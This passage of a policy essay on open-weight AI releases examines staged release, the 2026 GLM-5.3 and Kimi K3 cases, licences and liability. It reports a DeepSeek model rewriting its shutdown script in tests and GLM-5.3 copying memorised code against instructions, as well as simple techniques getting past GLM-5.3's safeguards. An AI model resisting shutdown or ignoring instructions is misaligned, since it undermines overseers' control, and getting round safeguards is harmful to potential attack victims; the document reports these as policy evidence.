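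Five months later, most of the hospitals have repaired the flaws that Alder found, and another company's open-weight model breaks into 5 of the 10 original networks. The framework calls for new tests when the release mode changes, so the company behind Alder repeats the tests before offering the model for download. With the repairs in place, Alder now breaks into 2 networks, and the company may reasonably move it to green. If Alder had broken into the defended networks in the first round, the company would have suspended the release.

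A sceptic could dispute nearly every step. If only "most" hospitals are protected, some remain exposed, and the framework doesn't specify how many are too many. An advocate of openness could reply that the five-month wait deprived small hospitals of a tool they could have run themselves. The framework usefully requires both people to identify which dimension they disagree about, but the company cannot use it to determine who is right.

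### Other ways to set the conditions

The tiered proposal from the Centre for Future Generations starts from a stricter presumption, requiring evidence of safety before release. Özcan and colleagues would also tighten the conditions as models become more capable. According to the related article in Transformer, the weights of the most advanced models might one day go only to verified users for approved purposes. This would be a gated download, so the weights could still leak, and a leak would matter most for these models.

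Both approaches would hold Alder back at first, but they could differ over a model that nobody has tested well. The tiered proposal would keep such a model closed. Tse and colleagues ask assessors to report the uncertainty and take it into account, but they don't say how much uncertainty should stop a release.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites the AI researcher David Krueger, who told the Canadian parliament that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe. In the same month, despite extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Requiring proof of safety would therefore keep every very capable model closed.

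Thinking Machines leans more towards openness and aims at each step for the most open option that the evidence supports. For its own models Inkling and Inkling-Small, which are below the frontier, the company ran internal tests, including harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, and gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what comparable open-weight models already gave, so the company judged that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

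That is a marginal-risk argument, and the plan's public stages played little part in it. Axios reported that Inkling's full weights were already on Hugging Face when it launched in July 2026. Skipping the stages for a model that adds little is consistent with the plan. But Inkling has not tested the harder part, which is how the company would behave with a model well ahead of every other open one.

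All of these schemes depend on suitable tests, and few developers seem to run them. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that developers mostly use tests designed for closed models, which miss the risks specific to published weights. Proportional evaluation means fitting the tests to those risks. They checked 37 families of open-weight models, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, for four evaluation approaches. They found all four for only one family, and none for most. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but an outsider could not use the reported results to put most of these models in a zone.

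Better tests of the original model would still not cover modified versions of it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* stresses that people can produce any number of these versions that nobody evaluates before use.

### Gatekeepers and incumbents

Whoever controls access to a model can use that control to favour allies or keep out critics. A company that vets researchers may refuse the one most likely to embarrass it. A start-up that needs a rival's permission to fine-tune a model is in a weak position. Solaiman warns that gating leaves critical decisions with the deploying organisation, which helps concentrate power. According to an industry letter on open-weight models published by Microsoft (2026), relying on a few closed providers also weakens competition and creates single points of failure, since closed models too can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

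This is a good argument against permanent restriction by the companies themselves. It is weaker against a short delay with published conditions, because competitors would still get the model a few months later. Developers could also let an independent body choose which researchers get access, publish the grounds for refusing anyone and allow appeals. None of the schemes discussed here sets this out in enough detail to reassure a small competitor.

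The cost of testing also favours large companies, though limiting the heaviest duties to models near the frontier removes much of this problem. A small team that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is a harder case, because it can produce a dangerous model on a tiny budget.

### Thresholds that suit the developer

Z.ai publishes open-weight models and helped write the framework for deciding when to publish them. That does not make the framework wrong, and a developer knows things about releases that outsiders do not. But because the framework gives no numbers, a developer that wants to publish will tend to judge that society is resilient. Tse and colleagues accept that people with different tolerances for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model.

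Numerical thresholds would be of limited help, because a developer can also choose the test. The review of gpt-oss by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests how much can depend on that choice. Performance had already passed the baselines in three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, seemed especially important to whether a model counted as "High" capability. METR asked for further checks on that test. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent. The outside review evidently improved the work, though OpenAI still decided which advice to take.

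Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers describe the attacker they have in mind by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly publish their plan of analysis before a trial so that they cannot choose a flattering one afterwards. In Alder's case, this would prevent the company from claiming after a bad result that it had only been worried about amateurs.

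A published plan still needs someone to enforce it. Zhang notes that companies' commitments to restrict models above some threshold are largely untested under pressure. British and American agencies have recognised release limits as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but have no clear mechanism for imposing them.

### When another laboratory publishes anyway

Özcan and colleagues concede that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous. If five developers have equally dangerous models and each is independently 80% likely to withhold its model, the chance that all five do so is only about 33% (0.8⁵), and a sixth cautious developer cannot improve those odds.

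However, restraint by any one of the five is still useful. It raises the chance that nobody publishes the ability from zero to 41%, which is the chance that the other four also hold back (0.8⁴). The objection is strongest when there are many developers, or when one of them is certain to publish.

Even then, restraint can gain time. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Restraint by one laboratory usually gains less than that. On Raschka's figures, if Moonshot AI had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026 would have been at most 84 days further behind, and fewer if some other model lay between Kimi and Amazon's Ergo. A delay of that length is of little use if nobody has told defenders what to repair.

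Restraint also puts the laboratory that shows it at a disadvantage, while everyone shares the benefit. Customers who want an open-weight model will go to whoever still publishes one. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because most capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and American restraint would leave the market to them. This could improve the models that ordinary businesses build on. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, since an attacker can download whichever model is most useful. For preventing misuse, the number of developers who accept the same limit matters more than which country they come from.

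## A test case: GLM-5.3 and the dispute over open-weight models in 2026

Two Chinese models tested most of these ideas in practice in the summer of 2026. The first, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, started an argument about whether the United States should restrict open-weight models. The second, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was good enough at attacking software that its staged release mattered.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

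Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The model came close enough to the best American ones to unsettle Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Officials in Washington had two complaints about Chinese models. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his agency regarded distillation (training one model on another's outputs) by Chinese companies as intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that the United States did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models, so it is unclear what Bessent's demand would have meant in practice. Some officials were also reportedly considering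 banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

The worry about security was premature in K3's case. On 23 July, before the weights were due, UK AISI and CAISI published results from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. The test uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. K3 did not gain full control of its target on any of them, while the best closed models did so on 20, on average. K3 finished the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 and 7 for the two best closed models. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks, so a more capable successor with similar safeguards would be a real problem.

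### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter from 25 companies (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. In *Open letters about AI development*, the developer Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to stop the government from limiting open-weight models on safety grounds.

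The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights with the open source software that now supports most of the internet. The signatories argue that open-weight models let businesses use cheap models for simple jobs, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions". They want targeted laws against unlawful copying of closed models but oppose broad action against distillation, which developers also use legitimately.

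Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had not signed. He replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do whether or not the weights were public. His second main fear was that models would be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or would not behave as intended. He accepted that open weights might make this second danger worse, but argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

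Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agreed with the signatories about access and competition but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, because vaccines take years to develop and distribute.

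The two sides were closer than the publicity suggested. Both opposed a ban, both wanted narrow rules on distillation, and the signatories also praised rigorous evaluation. They differed mainly over whether the government should require testing before release.

### What each side stood to gain

Nvidia sells chips, and The State of AI, an online publication, notes that thousands of companies running their own models would buy more chips than a handful of large providers. Microsoft sells closed models through its cloud service and also hosts open ones, so it earns money from both. The same article reasoned that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed the letter because they would profit from restrictions on foreign open-weight rivals. Two of the three then signed. Commercial interest is evidently a poor guide to who would sign, though signing was also easy, since the letter commits nobody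 to publishing anything.

OpenAI supported both positions. It backed the letter while warning about distillation and calling for a national framework to evaluate new models, though it had not explained this framework in detail. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to back the letter, and it took the criticism for a business model that all three companies depend on. Free models of nearly equal quality threaten Anthropic's sales, and both chip controls and compulsory tests could slow down the companies that make them. However, Amodei also opposed the ban on business use, which would have protected those sales most directly, and this is some evidence that he meant what he said.

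### When a testing rule would amount to a ban

Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that scrutiny of open-weight models could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Other advocates feared that treating distillation as theft would in effect restrict even open models developed without it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worried that researchers could lose access to Chinese models.

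Whether compulsory testing would amount to a ban depends on what counts as passing, and Amodei's post does not say what should happen to a model that fails. If a model had to remain harmless after an attacker fine-tuned it, the developer of a closed model that failed could add filters, restrict fine-tuning and try again. The developer of an open-weight model would have no such remedy, so above some level of ability every open-weight model would fail a test that closed models could pass. The rule would then effectively ban the most capable open-weight models. If the rule only required developers to run the tests and publish the results, it would ban nothing, but developers could still release a model that had done alarmingly badly.

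The industry proposals that Amodei welcomed would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. This answers much of the complaint about small competitors, but it does not help a company whose business is publishing models near the frontier. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests regulating capability, risk and "enforceable controls" instead of openness. Downloadable models lack such controls, so this approach would not be neutral between open and closed models.

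Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks agreement is possible on biological weapons, because they threaten China too. For cyberattacks, however, an article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments focus on securing computer systems instead. Governments should do that whatever they decide about testing, but some warning before each new model arrives would make it easier.

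### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the weights would be held back for two weeks while the company tested and strengthened the controls. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

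During the delay, only selected security partners and verified users could use the most sensitive functions. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, had worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms and laboratories including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including more than 1,000 of medium or high risk, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). Some of the flaws were in Android, Windows and macOS. Z.ai also opened OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws.

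Z.ai described three layers of protection. The first blocks abusive requests before they reach the model, the second checks the purpose of a task while the model works on it, and the third is the model's training to refuse. According to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, Z.ai said at the time that only the third layer would still work once the weights were public.

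ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds. On 17 August, about three weeks after OpenAI had signed the letter, its president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills. Z.ai still released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

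### How capable the model was

By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws than Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos 5, scoring 84.5% to 83.8% on the CyberGym test. It was well behind at turning flaws into attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), followed on 29 September and compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and given it only to selected defenders because it could build complete exploits by itself. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and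 Mythos Preview in 56. The researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find unknown flaws in a browser and confirmed in an isolated environment that an attack using them worked.

The table lists these counts with other results on the same benchmark. The percentages for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from UK AISI and CAISI, and the other two come from Z.ai.

| Model | Score on ExploitBench | Attempts that produced a complete exploit |
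|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 50 of 410 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | not reported | 56 of 410 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0% | not reported |

The benchmark gives credit for progress towards an exploit, so a score of 54.4% is consistent with 50 successes in 410 attempts (12%), and K3 could score 32% without completing an exploit. The six-attempt difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is small enough to be due to chance. On this test, then, an open-weight model roughly matched a closed one that was four to five months older. That gap is near the short end of AISI's estimate of four to seven months. At least for building exploits, GLM-5.3 had repeated Mythos Preview's jump on the usual schedule, which AISI had declined to predict.

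Both companies had reasons to present the model as formidable, since Z.ai was selling it to security firms and Anthropic had long warned that such models would spread, but other testers found similar results. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested the published version on 13 simulated attacks, based partly on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, coordinate several steps and recover from failures. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

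*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test by Irregular, in which the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open source code. Code memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers told it not to. Memorised code may therefore inflate scores for finding flaws in well-known software, though Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too. The model's failure to follow instructions is also a problem for defenders, because a company that runs such a model on its own network needs it to stay within limits.

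### Lax safeguards, or no lasting ones

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They called GLM-5.3's protection lax and concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious users could do. The model also refused none of Irregular's tasks. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026), in a machine-written summary of a report by The Decoder, said that versions without safeguards were already circulating online.

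The comparison with Claude is accurate, but the two models are not fully comparable. Anthropic can add filters and monitoring to a model it hosts, whereas a downloaded GLM-5.3 has only its training. If users can get around even robust training, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had warned, better refusals would have delayed a professional team very little, and Anthropic's real objection should be to publishing the weights at all. Z.ai can still fairly be criticised for not providing better refusals, which would have made misuse harder for amateurs who may not know how to fine-tune a model or where to find an altered copy.

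证券时报's article of 30 September contains no new reply from Z.ai to Anthropic's criticism. It refers instead to the three layers announced in August, two of which are not included in the download. The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November uses this staged release as an example. But the framework's standard is what a skilled attacker could make a model do, and by that standard refusals matter little.

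### What the delay achieved

The stated purpose of the two weeks was to complete the safety evaluation and strengthen the model's defences. Tests of the published version suggest that the strengthening did not work. CAISI's results came out about three weeks after the weights, Anthropic's a month after and Irregular's two months after, all too late for anyone to respond by withholding the model. By contrast, government testers published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due, even though Moonshot AI's interval was shorter than Z.ai's.

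The delay could also have helped defenders by letting them repair flaws before attackers had the model. How much it helped depends on how many of the 2,436 flaws found had been repaired by the software's owners by the end of August. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* mentions a public ledger for disclosing the flaws, which should let outsiders check. Two weeks is very little time to repair software that runs on hundreds of millions of phones. Defenders got more help from the months when only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview, during which they found over 10,000 flaws in critical software.

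No delay in releasing GLM-5.3 could have removed the danger that attackers would use it to exploit published security fixes. Software makers often publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the correction to work out the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with the Firefox browser. The model used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing. A victim would only have had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Every new fix creates another such opportunity, so a head start for defenders soon runs out. Mozilla and other software makers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

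The experiment shows what an attacker could do, but it is not evidence that anyone has done it. Before GLM-5.3 existed, Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would gain most from running a capable model privately, with no company watching, and could use it to manage several break-ins at once. This is plausible, but it does not show how many attacks GLM-5.3 has caused, and victims may never learn which model an attacker used.

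### How the release measures up

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model with a permissive licence, but like most leading releases of 2026, it probably doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Its size is also uncertain, as The Batch reports 320 billion weights and eWeek reports 700 billion. The practice environments that Z.ai used would be more valuable than the weights or the licence for studying how a model learns to attack software.

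The release added a good deal of marginal risk. Earlier open-weight models could not reliably build complete exploits, if they could build them at all, and the closed models that could were restricted by registration, filters or both. Most criminals therefore could not easily use this ability, although Z.ai could say that it already existed. Le Fil IA reports that a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for only $20.40 in Anthropic's tests. The model appears to have belonged in the middle zone of Z.ai's own framework and to have moved to public download before anyone had shown that the extra measures worked.

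GLM-5.3 also brought benefits, but fewer of them came from publishing the weights than Z.ai's supporters might think. Z.ai's partners found the 2,436 flaws under controlled access. By 16 September, 100 security firms had built GLM models into their products, according to 证券时报, and Z.ai said cybersecurity was the first specialised field in which GLM-5.3 had earned large-scale revenue. Customers who pay for a hosted service do not need public weights. The people who do need them are defenders who cannot send their code to another company, researchers who want to examine the model, and users who fear that an American or Chinese provider will cut them off. None of these figures measures how many such people there are. Z.ai gained a new line of business, though its shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement, according to KrASIA.

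### Disagreements about facts and about values

Z.ai, its rival and outside testers all found that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open-weight models, and hardly anyone disputes this. The main factual disagreement is over whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The signatories of the industry letter think it helps defenders more, while Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. Researchers could narrow this disagreement by counting how many of the flaws found with GLM-5.3 were repaired before anyone exploited them, and how often investigators find that open-weight models were used in real attacks. The results would apply to software and would not settle the same question for biology.

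The value of a delay is also a factual question. Z.ai's timetable was reasonable for most of the serious flaws if software owners had repaired them within two weeks, but not if they needed six months.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for harm avoids needless restrictions, but it means that people are hurt before anyone acts, and by then nobody can recall the model. Testing first protects those people but sometimes holds back a model that would have done more good than harm, so choosing between the two approaches requires a value judgement about which mistake is worse.

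People also disagree about who should have a dangerous ability. Anthropic's arrangement lets a company choose which defenders get the best tools, and it may leave out a hospital in a country that Washington distrusts. The hospital can have the tools under Z.ai's arrangement, but so can a gang that wants to extort it. Someone who fears concentrated power may accept more break-ins to avoid depending on Anthropic. The hospital's patients, whom nobody consulted in July or August, might choose differently.

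## Who is responsible after release: licences, liability and hosting platforms

Z.ai could decide who used GLM-5.3 until it published the model's weights at the end of August 2026. Since then, it has been unable to see or stop most users. It also cannot trace misuse back to its source, a problem Tse and colleagues note for open-weight developers in general.

Arguments about who is responsible after release often mix up three questions that can have different answers: who caused a harm, who could have prevented it, and who must pay compensation or accept a penalty for it.

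### From developer to user

Suppose a company publishes an image generator called Linnet. A hobbyist fine-tunes it on nude photographs and uploads the result to a hosting platform. A small firm builds that version into a phone app that makes clothed people look naked, and a student uses the app on a classmate's photo.

The student chose to cause the harm, but everyone else in the chain contributed to it and could have prevented it. The company could have kept nude images out of the training data, and the platform could have removed the hobbyist's version. Yet the classmate may struggle to hold any of them responsible. The student may be anonymous and probably has little money, and the hobbyist may live abroad. The app firm is the best target because it profited from exactly this use, though it could close and reopen under another name.

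*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) discusses fake sexual images as a harm that no single actor can prevent. The guidance came out of a workshop that the Partnership on AI held with GitHub in April 2024. It lists 15 measures to prevent, detect or respond to harm, and names the actors best placed to carry out each one. The table applies the main measures to the people in Linnet's chain.

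| Actor | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Filter the training data, test for misuse, build in safeguards, write guidance, choose the licence and the stages of release | Cannot monitor or withdraw copies after release |
| Adapter | Filter its own data, test the altered model, keep or strengthen the safeguards | May lack money for testing and know little about the original data |
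| Hosting platform | Check documentation, remove or hide models, suspend accounts | Cannot watch what people do with downloads |
| Application builder | Filter requests and answers, monitor users, label AI-generated content, close accounts | Cannot foresee every misuse; monitoring is costly for a small firm |
| User | Follow the terms and report problems | Nobody supervises someone who runs the model at home |

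Most people get their models from a few hosting platforms, so intervening there could have a wide effect. However, a platform's penalties depend on user accounts, so they affect people who upload models more than people who download them. Srikumar and colleagues consider having platforms review a model's documentation before it goes online, but warn that this would work poorly for developers who often revise their models and could turn a neutral platform into a publisher. Reviewing every upload by hand is also unrealistic with millions of models on Hugging Face. Acting on complaints takes less work, but somebody has usually been harmed by then. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face adds a conflict of interest, because the platform now has to police the models of both its owner and its owner's competitors.

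A platform that also runs models for its users can do much more, and so can a company that runs a downloaded model in its own product. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. A firm that downloads such a model takes over the job of filtering, even if it doesn't realise it.

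Srikumar and colleagues also distinguish misuse, which is deliberate, from reckless use by people who are careless or badly informed. Better documentation might stop a clinic from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, but it would not stop the student, whose misuse is deliberate.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A developer can try to control later use through the licence. The best-known attempts are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. An Open RAIL licence, such as BLOOM's, lets anyone use, change and share a model free of charge, but it forbids a list of uses and requires people who pass the model on to impose the same list. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses among the prohibited uses, and describes the licences as useful for expressing a developer's expectations but insufficient by themselves.

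Licences of this kind spread quickly. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) cites a study in which their share of models rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that their share of downloads was also growing. But according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 models still have a permissive licence, while 17.8% have a custom licence with rules on use.

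The Open Source Initiative rejects such restrictions on use. Its definition of open source software forbids licences to exclude any field of endeavour, a rule that originally served mainly to stop them from shutting out businesses. The ban also has a practical reason, since a product may contain hundreds of open components. If each came with its own list of forbidden uses, the builder would have to check them all and guess what each author meant by "harm". Some lists would also be inhumane, as a licence could just as easily forbid use by trade unions or abortion clinics.

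Supporters of use restrictions can reply that a developer who expects a model to help a secret police force has good reason to refuse permission. That seems fair, but the refusal deters only people who care about breaking a licence. Normally only the owner of the rights or its agent can enforce the terms, and Srikumar and colleagues note that someone would have to fund enforcement. They also worry that restrictions could push users towards less restricted models that are less safe.

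Meta's experience with Llama shows how little a developer can do when someone ignores its licence terms. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's terms forbade military use. The company called the use unauthorised, but it could not take the weights back, and a lawsuit in China would have had little chance of succeeding. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta could make that exception because it had set the restriction itself, which is a reason not to treat a licence as a substitute for law.

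### Do restrictions survive when people adapt a model?

An Open RAIL licence works only if everyone who adapts the model passes the restrictions on. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, checked how often this happens. They collected the records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They found 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. A program classified the licences. In a sample of 200 texts that a person also checked, 96% of the licences the program marked as restrictive were restrictive, and it found 91% of the restrictive ones.

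The share of models with visible evidence of the restrictions halved every 1.31 adaptations. At that rate, about 59% of models still show the restrictions after one adaptation and about 20% after three (0.5^(3/1.31) ≈ 0.20). Merging a restricted model with an unrestricted one also seemed to weaken restrictions. The merged model had a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases, compared with 4.5% when all the parents were restricted. The difference is small, and the age of the models may explain part of it.

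Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could tell from public records which rules applied to a model. They counted the answer as unclear if the model's own licence information was missing, or if information about its ancestors was missing or contradictory. The share of models with a clear answer fell below 20% at the seventh step, which they call the governance horizon. That name understates the problem, because only 38% of models had a clear answer after a single step, and most adapted models are only a few steps from the original.

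These figures measure what people can see, which may differ from what the law requires. A restriction may still bind an adapter who never mentioned it, or prove unenforceable even if everyone copies it faithfully. In practice, a company choosing a model often cannot find out which terms it is accepting.

Platforms could fill in missing licences automatically from a model's ancestors. In simulations, this made no difference to the horizon until platforms did it for more than half of the models with missing information, because many of those models have no ancestor with a known licence. Requiring every model to declare a licence, and treating it as restricted if there was nothing to inherit, worked better. Applying that rule to 75% of the gaps raised the average horizon from 7 steps to nearly 20. Part of this gain comes from the default, which completes a model's record by labelling it "restricted"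 even if nobody meant to restrict it.

Licence restrictions are lost even more often when a model is built into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that specialised AI licences, including those designed to prohibit uses such as surveillance, survived in only 4.2% of these cases. It advises owners who need compliance to use contracts or gated access. Either would give the owner a known person to hold to the terms, but would remove much of the openness.

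### Liability or a safe harbour?

If licences cannot control later use, the law could make developers pay for some of the harm that results. Under liability for foreseeable harm, a developer would owe compensation for harm that it should have expected and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. A safe harbour would instead protect developers from such claims if they publish their models openly. Supporters of the two approaches disagree on four points.

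| Point | For liability | For a safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Developers know that some people will remove the safeguards | They cannot know which of millions of users will do harm, or how |
| Control | Only the developer can filter the original data or keep the weights private | After release, the developer controls nothing |
| Cause | The developer supplied the means | Someone else chose to use them for harm |
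| Incentives | Developers who never pay for harm will take too little care | Developers who give models away cannot recover the cost, so they will stop publishing |

Foreseeable misuse alone is too weak a reason to hold a developer liable, since every knife maker can foresee a stabbing. It is more reasonable to ask whether testing would have revealed a serious danger that existing tools did not already pose. The legal standard would have to cover what competent testing would have found as well as what the developer knew, because otherwise developers could best protect themselves from liability by not testing.

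Developers control a model before release and lose much of that control afterwards, so it makes sense to judge them on what they did before release. If someone else deliberately uses the model to commit a crime, there is good reason to blame that person first. But this does not always excuse whoever carelessly provided the means, just as it would not always excuse a gun owner who left a loaded weapon in a school.

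The best argument for a safe harbour is about incentives. Suppose 2 million people use a model, and one in 100,000 of them causes $50,000 of harm. The total is $1 million across 20 cases. A company that charges its users could cover this by adding 50 cents to each bill, but a university that gives the same model away could not recover the money from users. *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) accordingly argues that policy should support open developers and fund monitoring and safeguards. Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* reports on a similar policy brief, which considers liability for downstream harm especially problematic for open developers.

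But this argument is more about a developer's money than its openness. Nvidia can afford insurance, and DeepSeek has customers who pay for its hosted service. A safe harbour for every open developer would protect these companies as fully as it protects the university, and could tempt a company to publish a risky model to escape responsibility for it.

A conditional safe harbour could combine the two approaches. The law could protect a developer that had tested its model with the safeguards removed, published the results and acted on any serious danger it found. A developer that hid a bad result or advertised a harmful use would lose the protection. Anyone who deliberately removed safeguards would be responsible for the new version as if they had developed it. A hosting platform would have to act once someone reported a harmful model. An application builder would be responsible for its product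 like any other manufacturer.

In Linnet's case, the classmate could claim against the student, the hobbyist and the app firm, and against the platform if it had ignored a complaint. The company would not be liable if it had taken reasonable care over its training data. Few real developers would meet that standard yet, judging by how rarely Paskov and colleagues found suitable tests. One of the scheme's main benefits would be to encourage developers to run such tests.

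The scheme would still not help victims who could not identify the adapter or enforce a judgment against one abroad. It would also do little about a catastrophic attack, because no developer could pay for the damage. That risk has to be addressed through conditions on release.

Some law already takes this approach. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but does not cover free and open source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable. In China, the Supreme People's Court bases liability for generative AI software on fault, so a victim has to show more than harm, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Official commentary on the court's opinion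 adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

### The European exemption for open source models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts four basic duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning those who develop such models and put them on the European market. Under Article 53, they must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
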